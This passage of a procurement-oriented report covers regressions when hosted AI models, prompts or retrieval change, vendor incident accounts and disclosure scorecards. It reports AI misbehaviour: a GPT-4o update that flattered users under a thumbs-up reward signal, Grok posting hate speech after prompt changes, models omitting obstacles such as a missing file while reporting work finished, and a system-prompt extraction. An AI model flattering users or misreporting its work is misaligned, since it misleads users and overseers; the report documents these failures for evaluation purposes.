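In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) dealt with the randomness by asking each model every question 50 times. In July and August 2026, they gave 900 public test questions to three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model name, and collected 135,000 answers. They counted a question as better or worse only if its share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. As a check, they shuffled the answers between the two versions being compared 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, which produced no false changes.

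The table gives their results for 500 questions of specialist knowledge, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts with exact instructions to follow.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Questions better | Questions worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
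| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The top row is close to the city's invented numbers. In the bottom row, the fall of 3.9 points shrinks to 0.04 under lenient marking, which ignores surface formatting, so formatting accounts for nearly all of the fall. Formatting also accounted for part of the drop in the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions.

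These rates are probably higher than the city would see. Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models got right only some of the time, because other questions can't show much change. They rejected several well-known tests as too easy. A chatbot that already gets 90 per cent of its questions right has less room to change.

Studies of open-weight models cover more upgrades, though all of these models are small. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared the old and new models from five upgrades on six tests, with one answer per question and randomness switched off. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations, but in every one the new model got some questions wrong that the old model had got right. These new errors ranged from 2.6 per cent of the old model's correct answers (31 of 1,196, for Qwen 2.5 to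 Qwen 3 on school mathematics) to 55 per cent (248 of 449, for two versions of Mistral on a harder mathematics test). The newer Mistral model's average on that test was still 1.8 points higher. The old models got fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions right, so some of the new errors on those tests are probably on questions the old models had guessed correctly.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average score rose by 2.8 points, with results reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. Half of these 560 questions moved by 90 points or more, which is better evidence that the changes are real than Cacioli's check for chance. That check would allow up to 299 worse questions, which is also about the limit one would get by tossing a coin for each of the 560. It therefore appears to test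 whether the changes lean in one direction, not whether they are real, so 254 falling within the limit doesn't show that the declines are due to chance.

The same study's result for the upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 is harder to interpret, because the paper gives two counts of changed questions, 426 and 591. Either 21 or 30 per cent of the questions therefore changed, while the average gain was 1.6 points. The losses clustered by subject, in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen, so a buyer with legal questions could get worse answers after an upgrade that helped most other users. Comparing a single run of each version missed 42 per cent of the Llama questions that had changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise.

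Large average improvements can hide losses too. *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) compared GPT-4 with GPT-5 on 26 questions about graphs of motion and reported that the average score rose from 43 to 84 per cent. On one question the score fell from 82 to 40 per cent, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as answers. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), which measured conduct instead of correctness, found that GPT-5 dropped 2.44 points on advice restraint (95 per cent interval 1.67 to 3.17, from 30 scenarios). The overall score hid this drop, most of which GPT-5.4 recovered. For a benefits chatbot instructed never to guess an entitlement, advice restraint could matter more than the overall score.

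Some swaps have little measurable effect. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) moved an agent between three models while keeping its stored state the same. The agent's rate of compliance after pressure differed by 3.3 points between GLM and Gemma, but by 0.7 points between GLM and DeepSeek, which is within the noise. These figures are averages, so they could hide changes in opposite directions.

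### Training a new version to agree with the old one

Developers can try to prevent new errors during training. One method is distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the old model's probabilities. Another is to combine several models, since their individual quirks partly cancel out. A third method, as summarized in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), keeps the old model running and either chooses between the two predictions or blends them in each case.

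Most of the early work was on classifiers, which pick from a fixed list of labels. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, a project at Apple, extended it to models that write text. They studied products built from a general model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task. When the general model changes, the developer has to train a new adapter, and MUSCLE adds a step:

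1. Train one adapter for the old model and one for the new model, on the same task.
2. Copy the new adapter and continue training the copy.
3. At each token of the training text, check whether the copy predicts the token correctly. If it does, pull its probabilities towards those of the new model. If it doesn't, pull them towards those of the old one.

The quantity that training minimises is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i^{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,p_i) + (1-m_i)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i^{\text{new}}\,\Vert\,p_i)\right]$$

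where $p_i$ is the copy's set of probabilities for token $i$, $m_i$ is 1 if the copy gets that token wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

The best result came from the upgrade from Llama 1 to Llama 2, on a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short text. With ordinary retraining, average accuracy barely changed, from 72.7 to 72.9 per cent, but on 10.3 per cent of all questions the new model made an error that the old one had not. MUSCLE cut that share to 6.1 per cent, a reduction of about 40 per cent. It also raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent, so part of the reduction may come from the model making fewer errors overall.

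MUSCLE was much less effective when the old model was far weaker than the new one. For Microsoft's Phi 1 and Phi 1.5 on school mathematics, it removed only 2 per cent of the new errors and lowered accuracy by 3 points. The old model had solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so it offered little worth imitating. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a later paper, covers image classifiers that gain new categories. It tries to preserve the model's original margins between the right answer and the other old categories.

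MUSCLE needs the weights of both versions, so a city that rents a hosted model can't use it. The city might instead send risky questions to the old model for as long as the vendor offers it. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest tenth of questions in three cases, using signals from inside the models. Only one case showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points on a small programming test. Risky questions are hard to identify. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence was a good guide when the old answer was already known to be right, but otherwise it was only slightly better than guessing.

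### Prompt edits and borrowed prompts

Changing the prompt alone can alter about as many answers as changing the model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested system prompts tuned for each of 11 models on the other ten, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. The transferred prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average. About one answer in ten differed from the same model's answer under its baseline prompt.

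Prompt edits that preserve meaning can still change how a model performs. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which neutral reformatting moved models by up to eight places in a ranking. The format that suited one model was also a poor predictor of what would suit another. Xu and Wu cite work by Dong and colleagues in which versions of GPT-4o followed instructions less accurately after the researchers paraphrased the prompts. Because these results concern accuracy and rankings, the city can't use them to predict whether its warmer tone in month 5 will change what the chatbot refuses to answer.

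When the vendor replaces the model, the city has to decide whether to keep a prompt that it wrote for the old one. Experiments on carrying prompts across models give mixed results:

- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried tuned prompts on other models with 559 chess puzzles. Of 49 pairings, 31 improved, 16 got worse and two stayed the same.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to their essentials for each of six models and ran them on the other five. Most still worked, but with randomness switched off, the one shortened for Qwen 2.5 failed on every other model.
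- *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) tuned instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a single bracket-matching task. They raised the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 72.5 to 80 per cent, but Flash itself reached 91.

Most of these pairings are between rival models or between sizes of one model, whereas a buyer usually moves from a model to its successor. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes such a move at Tursio, a software company whose product turns questions in plain English into database commands, as OpenAI retired the models the product used. The company's old prompts passed all its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview.

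The old prompts left some requirements for the model to infer. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, so when a user asked about the last three months, it no longer added the command to sort the results by date. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes returned output in a format that the company's software couldn't read. The engineers wrote new prompts that specified the format and rules and included worked examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

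Both perfect scores somewhat overstate how well the prompts work, because Tursio revises its prompts until the tests pass. The company recognised that its regression tests covered only the existing workload, so it built a further set of 110 questions from customers' use for later migrations.

### Changes to retrieval

This report has less evidence about changes to retrieval than about changes to the model or the prompt. The retrieval evidence comes from one controlled experiment, which replaced keyword search with newer methods and checked the final answers on a single collection. The experiment didn't test swapping one embedding model for another, as the city's contractor did in month 7, or adding documents to a collection. Related research on search engines goes back to at least 2012, so the wider literature may fill some of these gaps.

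In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) started with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. They kept the documents and questions the same and replaced BM25 in turn with two embedding models, BGE and E5, and with SPLADE, a neural network that assigns weights to words. A search succeeded if the top results included at least one passage that human judges had marked as relevant. The table shows the results of switching to BGE when the system retrieved the top ten passages.

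| Collection | Questions | Successes with BM25 | Successes with BGE | Fixed | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 3,452 | 1,600 | 2,777 | 1,274 | 97 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 7,405 | 6,484 | 7,088 | 747 | 143 |
| FiQA (finance) | 648 | 306 | 462 | 184 | 28 |

Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions than BM25 did, but each also failed on some questions where BM25 had succeeded. These losses were larger when the system took only the top result, at 9 to 38 per cent of BM25's successes. Minor changes to BM25's own settings broke far fewer searches: 20 to 23 on Natural Questions, compared with 63 to 97 for the three replacements.

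The measured loss also depends on how success is defined. HotpotQA questions typically need facts from more than one passage, as would a benefits question that depends on both a savings limit and an age rule. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage to appear in the top ten, the replacements lost 12 to 17 per cent of BM25's successes on HotpotQA, compared with about 2 per cent under the looser definition.

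Losing a passage doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. To measure how often it did, the researchers gave the passages retrieved from HotpotQA to a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which stayed the same throughout. With BGE, 24 of the 143 newly failed searches turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The model had already got most of the other questions wrong with BM25's passages. Across the three replacements, these lost answers came to between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent of the questions for which BM25 had succeeded.

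That figure leaves out a probably larger group. Irankhah and Arif also sampled 143 of the 6,341 questions for which both BM25 and BGE had found a relevant passage, and nine of those answers went from right to wrong. At that rate, about 400 answers would have been lost across all 6,341 questions, compared with 24 from the failed searches. The equivalent estimates are about 80 for E5 and 460 for SPLADE. These estimates are rough because they rest on two to nine cases each, and for two of the three methods the same samples contained at least as many answers that went from wrong to right. But they suggest that a system can pass a search test even though its answers change, perhaps because the other passages in the top ten are different.

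Keeping BM25 alongside its replacement reduced the losses. Merging the two rankings into a single top ten cut BGE's newly failed searches on Natural Questions from 97 to 23, but also reduced the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873. On HotpotQA, merging led to fewer new failures and a larger net gain. Giving the model both top tens in full prevents every loss of this kind, but can double the amount of text it has to process.

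### Two changes at once

If the city switches the model and rewrites the prompt in the same week, it learns only the combined effect. Suppose that it could test all four combinations on its 1,000 questions and got these numbers of correct answers:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 900 | 870 |
| New model | 940 | 920 |

A city that tests only before and after both changes sees its score rise from 900 to 920 and keeps both. It would have done better with the new model and the old prompt, which score 940 together. The new prompt lowers the score by 30 answers with the old model and by 20 with the new one, so the city can't measure the prompt's effect once and subtract it. Rebuilding the index as a third change would bring the number of combinations to eight. Once the vendor retires the old model, the city can't fill in the top row.

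The effect of a model upgrade can depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Upgrading from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 caused regressions in 4.8 per cent of cases under one prompt and 11.5 per cent under another.

Changing only the model can also mislead, because the prompt may suit the old model better. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system whose models go out of service about once a year, warns against judging a candidate model with a poor prompt. One remedy is to test the new model twice, first with the old prompt and then with a rewritten one. In Tursio's figures for GPT-4.1, for example, the pass rate fell from 100 to 98 per cent when only the model changed, then returned to 100 when only the prompt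 changed.

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, point out that when a system uses retrieval, a wrong answer may come from the search, the model or both, and a correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked. To find which part failed, the city can store the retrieved passages with each answer and later give the old passages to the new model. If the answer is still wrong, that suggests a fault in the model or its prompt, and if it becomes right, that suggests a fault in the search.

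## Incidents at AI vendors: updates, faulty prompts and test-only versions

Unlike researchers, who can change one part of a system and keep the rest the same, vendors often change several parts of a live service at once, and outsiders may never learn what happened. But in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the maker of the chatbot Grok) each explained publicly how some of their changes had made their products worse. Their accounts include details that no outside test could recover, such as the wording of a prompt or the date of a repair. Several of the changes had passed a good deal of testing beforehand.

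### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a new version under the same name. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 4 and 9. With the new signal added, the flattering answer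 scores higher overall, 15 to 12.

The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thinks that together they made the model more flattering. It called this an early assessment and gave no results from removing the changes one at a time, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who try each new model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the launch tests measured flattery. Yet Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published description of how its models should behave has a section against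 it. A buyer whose pilot relied on user satisfaction could easily have approved the same update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for four to five days.

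According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt as an emergency fix, so they might differ even if the original prompt hadn't contributed to the flattery.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its launch process and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the quantitative results look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some users. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected only a subtle effect, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

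### Server faults at Anthropic in 2025

A model can get worse even when nobody has retrained it. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of poor or inconsistent answers. Anthropic eventually traced these to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models, as described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025):

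- A routing error, connected with how much text a model can take in at once, affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of them.
- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips corrupted some of the text that three models produced, starting on 25 August.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, disrupted the step that selects the most likely next tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

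*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, dates one Sonnet 4 bug, apparently the routing error, from 5 August to 4 September. The bug's effects grew from 29 August. A buyer who tested Sonnet 4 in the first three weeks of that period might have seen little effect, but the same test on 31 August could have given a noticeably worse score.

Using a snapshot would not have helped, because the bugs were in the servers and software around the model. The developer interface was among the affected services listed in the log. In Facchini's terms, this was version drift, though accidental.

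Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip and said it holds them to strict equivalence standards. It still relied heavily on users to discover the problem, and credited their detailed reports with helping to isolate the bugs. The search was harder because the bugs overlapped and each produced different symptoms on different machines. On 9 September, the log listed two bugs and an open investigation into complaints about another model, Opus 4.1, and only the later technical report described all three bugs.

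Anthropic promised more sensitive quality tests, more places to run them and better tools for investigating complaints. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, who thought this relied too much on broad evaluations. He noted that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed the outputs, whereas an automatic test could have checked them after every change.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had another run of complaints the following spring, this time about Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

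| Change | In use | Result of tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | No decline over several weeks |

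The first was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic explained it in a message inside the product and let users choose the old setting, but most kept the new default. The company reversed the change after customers said they preferred better answers to faster ones.

The second was a bug. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The model kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. Short test sessions would not have triggered the bug.

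Anthropic's staff were also using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment made the fault harder to reproduce, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public builds. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version customers get.

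The prompt edit can explain only some of the complaints, because users had been complaining since early March and the edit was in use for only the last four days of a period of almost seven weeks. It added a line telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final reply. Anthropic introduced the line on the day it released Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, but two older models also received it.

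After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a drop of 3 per cent for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic blamed the line in combination with other prompt changes, and gave no margin of error. Running more tests makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

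Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model after every edit to Claude Code's prompt, and to apply instructions written for one model only to that model. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make answers worse. The invented city's web team, which changed the chatbot's tone in month 5, had none of these controls.

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's developer interface. A buyer monitoring the models there would have seen nothing wrong, even while its own programmers struggled with Claude Code.

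### Grok's prompts

In 2025, xAI twice traced serious misbehaviour by Grok to its instructions. The first incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, according to the company's statement in Neowin (2025). Grok then inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed and xAI fixed the problem after a few hours.

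Whoever made the change bypassed the review process. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not edit them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The company did not identify the person responsible or explain how they had gained access. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

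A worse failure followed less than two months later. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the software around Grok, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning and took Grok offline after the update had been live for 16 hours, so at least three hours passed between noticing the problem and the shutdown.

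xAI removed and tested parts of the instructions to find the cause, and identified three lines. These lines instructed Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. According to xAI, the three together made Grok copy the views of the people it was replying to, including hate speech. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. The passages Engadget quotes describe this search in detail but mention no tests before the release.

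Early press reports gave a different cause. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behaviour to an instruction, added the previous weekend, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. xAI removed that line on 8 July but later blamed the old instructions. xAI's account is more specific and draws on experiments that outsiders could not repeat. Both sets of instructions may have contributed.

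The July incident also shows a limit of publishing prompts, the remedy xAI had promised in May. If another part of the software can add instructions while the system is running, the published text may not be everything the model receives.

### How often such faults happen

Vendors have the code, the prompts and the records of each release, so their accounts are good evidence of how a fault arose and how long it lasted. But because vendors choose which faults to explain, the accounts can't reliably show how often faults occur. In all five incidents many users could see the bad behaviour, which made it hard for the vendors to stay silent. A change that slightly worsened the advice given to a few hundred benefit claimants would attract far less attention. Even Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints about Claude Code from the usual variation in feedback.

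Readers also cannot calculate a failure rate from these accounts. OpenAI mentioned five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year but gave a full account only of the one it withdrew. Outside monitoring does not supply the missing information either, because none of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted gave details of the suspected changes.

The published durations may also be misleading. These incidents lasted from a few hours to almost seven weeks, and they might have gone on longer if users had not noticed the symptoms. Ordinary users may have no reason to complain about a missing safety filter. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a filtering gap that lasted 11 months and covered exchanges with contractors. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026, it also downgraded a risk verdict it had reached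 in February.

### Versions that only the testers saw

A tested system can also differ from the public one from the start. In April 2025, Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and pointed to a high rank on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The version on the site was a different one, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, and many people assumed it was the model they could download.

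Users of the released model soon noticed that it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the version on the site. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to write longer and more heavily formatted answers (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena criticised Meta for not making it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its rules and added the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

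heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental" and that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But a buyer who chose Llama 4 for its ranking would have relied on votes for a model it could not get. The buyer could have discovered this by comparing the exact name on the leaderboard with the name of the download.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shows that versions sharing a name can differ in many ways. In December 2024, OpenAI invited the non-profit ARC Prize to announce a preview version's results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and were hard for AI systems at the time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives the preview version's scores, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives those of the version released in April 2025.

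| Version of o3 | Setting | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Low compute | 75.7% |
| Preview | High compute, 172 times as much | 87.5% |
| Released | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released | Medium reasoning | 53% |

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It could process images as well as text, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also had less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model directly on it. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributed.

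The settings do not match either, so comparing the two "low" rows would be misleading. The released model's medium score is also slightly harsh, because the model returned no result for seven of the 100 puzzles and ARC Prize marked those wrong. It solved about 57 per cent of the other 93. On its high setting, the released o3 returned results for only 37 puzzles, probably the easier ones, and got 82 per cent of them right, so ARC Prize left that score off its leaderboard. These problems make the size of the gap with the preview uncertain, though they do not close it.

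Testers sometimes set the system up wrongly. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because the earlier runs were misconfigured. A buyer who had copied the original scores into a business case would have needed to check the change log to learn of the correction.

### The same model through another interface

Even testers who use the right model may access it differently from its users. Before the US elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, asking them questions about voting. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter,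 for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The objection is reasonable in principle, since a voter who uses the Claude website may get protections that a developer has to add. But the non-profit said it had got comparable results on the website. If so, the choice of interface explains little of Claude's error rate.

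In November 2026, OpenAI described such a difference in its own products. In two tests, its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists this among the main findings of OpenAI's safety report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

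The tests of the models may therefore overstate the problem for Codex users. A company that tries the models in Codex and then builds its own agent through the developer interface may underestimate it. Unless the company writes similar instructions and tests them, its agent may report a job as finished without mentioning a file it never found.

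## What vendors disclose and promise about versions

A buyer that cannot look inside a hosted system has to rely on the vendor's documents to learn which model it is using and how long that model will stay available. In separate 2026 studies of those documents, Abraham and Bucknall scored what vendors disclose about changes after release, and Facchini collected what vendors promise about notice and stability. Vendors publish a lot, especially about safety tests, but very little of it helps a buyer confirm that a published result applies to the model now serving its users.

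### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall wrote 29 questions about version names, changelogs, chatbots, model retirement, safety evaluations, repeatable outputs and outside monitoring. They used the questions to score nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. A company could earn up to 37 points, or 35 if it had no consumer chatbot, and the average was 16.4. OpenAI earned the most points (23), but Cohere earned a slightly larger share of its available points (22 of 35). Meta came last with 8, perhaps partly because its service had a waiting list for some of the study, which limited what the researchers could check.

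One person did all the scoring and linked each score to a quotation, a web address and a date. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. When no company met a criterion, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the zero. The zeros are therefore more reliable than the totals, which also depend on how many points each question carries.

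| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a model name that customers can fix on | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot behind a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
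| Lets outsiders match a served response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The difference between the first and fourth rows shows that a version number in a model's name does not guarantee that the model will stay the same. Aliases are even less reliable. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Even a published list of aliases may not show which version an alias refers to. Google Cloud's list showed "gemini-2.0-flash" pointing to "gemini-2.0-flash-001", but it showed "gemini-2.5-pro" pointing to itself.

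Changelogs cover new models and prices better than changes to existing models. Most of the companies Abraham and Bucknall reviewed do not document changes in the behaviour of individual versions; they count four that do in their text but three in their scores. None of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot is running.

### From a safety evaluation to the model in use

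To use a published safety evaluation as evidence, a buyer has to connect the model name the API returns to the snapshot the vendor tested and the content policy that applied to that snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall call this a chain of custody and found no complete chain at any of the nine companies.

OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety testing, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers can call a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores. A city that piloted gpt-5-2025-08-07 would have to assume that the scores describe that snapshot. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service, so a reader also can't tell which version of the policies applied during the tests.

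Anthropic comes closest to reporting results for the version that customers use. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which customers can call by a fixed name. But some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Those results are useful as a cautious estimate of risk, but they do not describe the product that customers get.

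The zero in the table's last row depends on how strictly the criterion is read. According to the scoring notes, a company passes if public information connects the model in its API to a particular evaluation. Opus 4.7 arguably meets that standard. Elsewhere, Abraham and Bucknall ask for a way to verify that the deployed weights, system prompt and filters match the tested ones, which no company provides. The stricter test is more useful to a buyer, because a model name in a response is only the vendor's statement.

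Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a content hash, a short code computed from the version's contents. This is stronger than a name because different contents produce a different code. Earlier versions remain available, so a buyer who records the code during a pilot can call the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as proof that vendors could tie evaluations to fixed versions if they chose to. It is good evidence that the record-keeping is feasible, but a customer who can't see the files can't recompute the hash and still has to trust the host to run the version the code identifies. The sealed hardware that Cai and colleagues tested would address that problem.

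Abraham and Bucknall also propose a set of events that would oblige vendors to disclose a change or test again.

### The same model from different hosts

Many buyers get a model through a cloud company instead of directly from its developer. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven such hosts on four questions. Six scored three points, and Fireworks AI scored two. The scores hardly separate the hosts, partly because an ordinary permanent identifier earns the same credit as Replicate's hash on the question about fixed versions.

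A model's retirement date can differ between its developer's own service and a cloud platform. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock continued to serve it for another eleven months.

A reseller can also drop a model before its developer does. GitHub gave 25 days' notice before removing GPT-4.1 from its coding assistant, Copilot, on 1 June (*Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1*, 2026), though OpenAI's API will serve the model until January 2027. DigitalOcean, another host, normally gives 14 days' notice but may follow the developer's schedule for models from companies such as OpenAI.

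A vendor can retire the same model on different dates in different products. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o and three other models would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April. When OpenAI retired two more ChatGPT models later that year, it gave 30 days' notice for one and 90 for the other. A city therefore has to track two sets of dates if its staff use ChatGPT and its public chatbot uses the API.

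### Limits on outside testing

Independent testers could fill some of the gaps in vendors' documents, but the vendors' terms may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking (running standard tests on models to compare them). Only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly, forbidding access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses about competing products that might also cover benchmarking.

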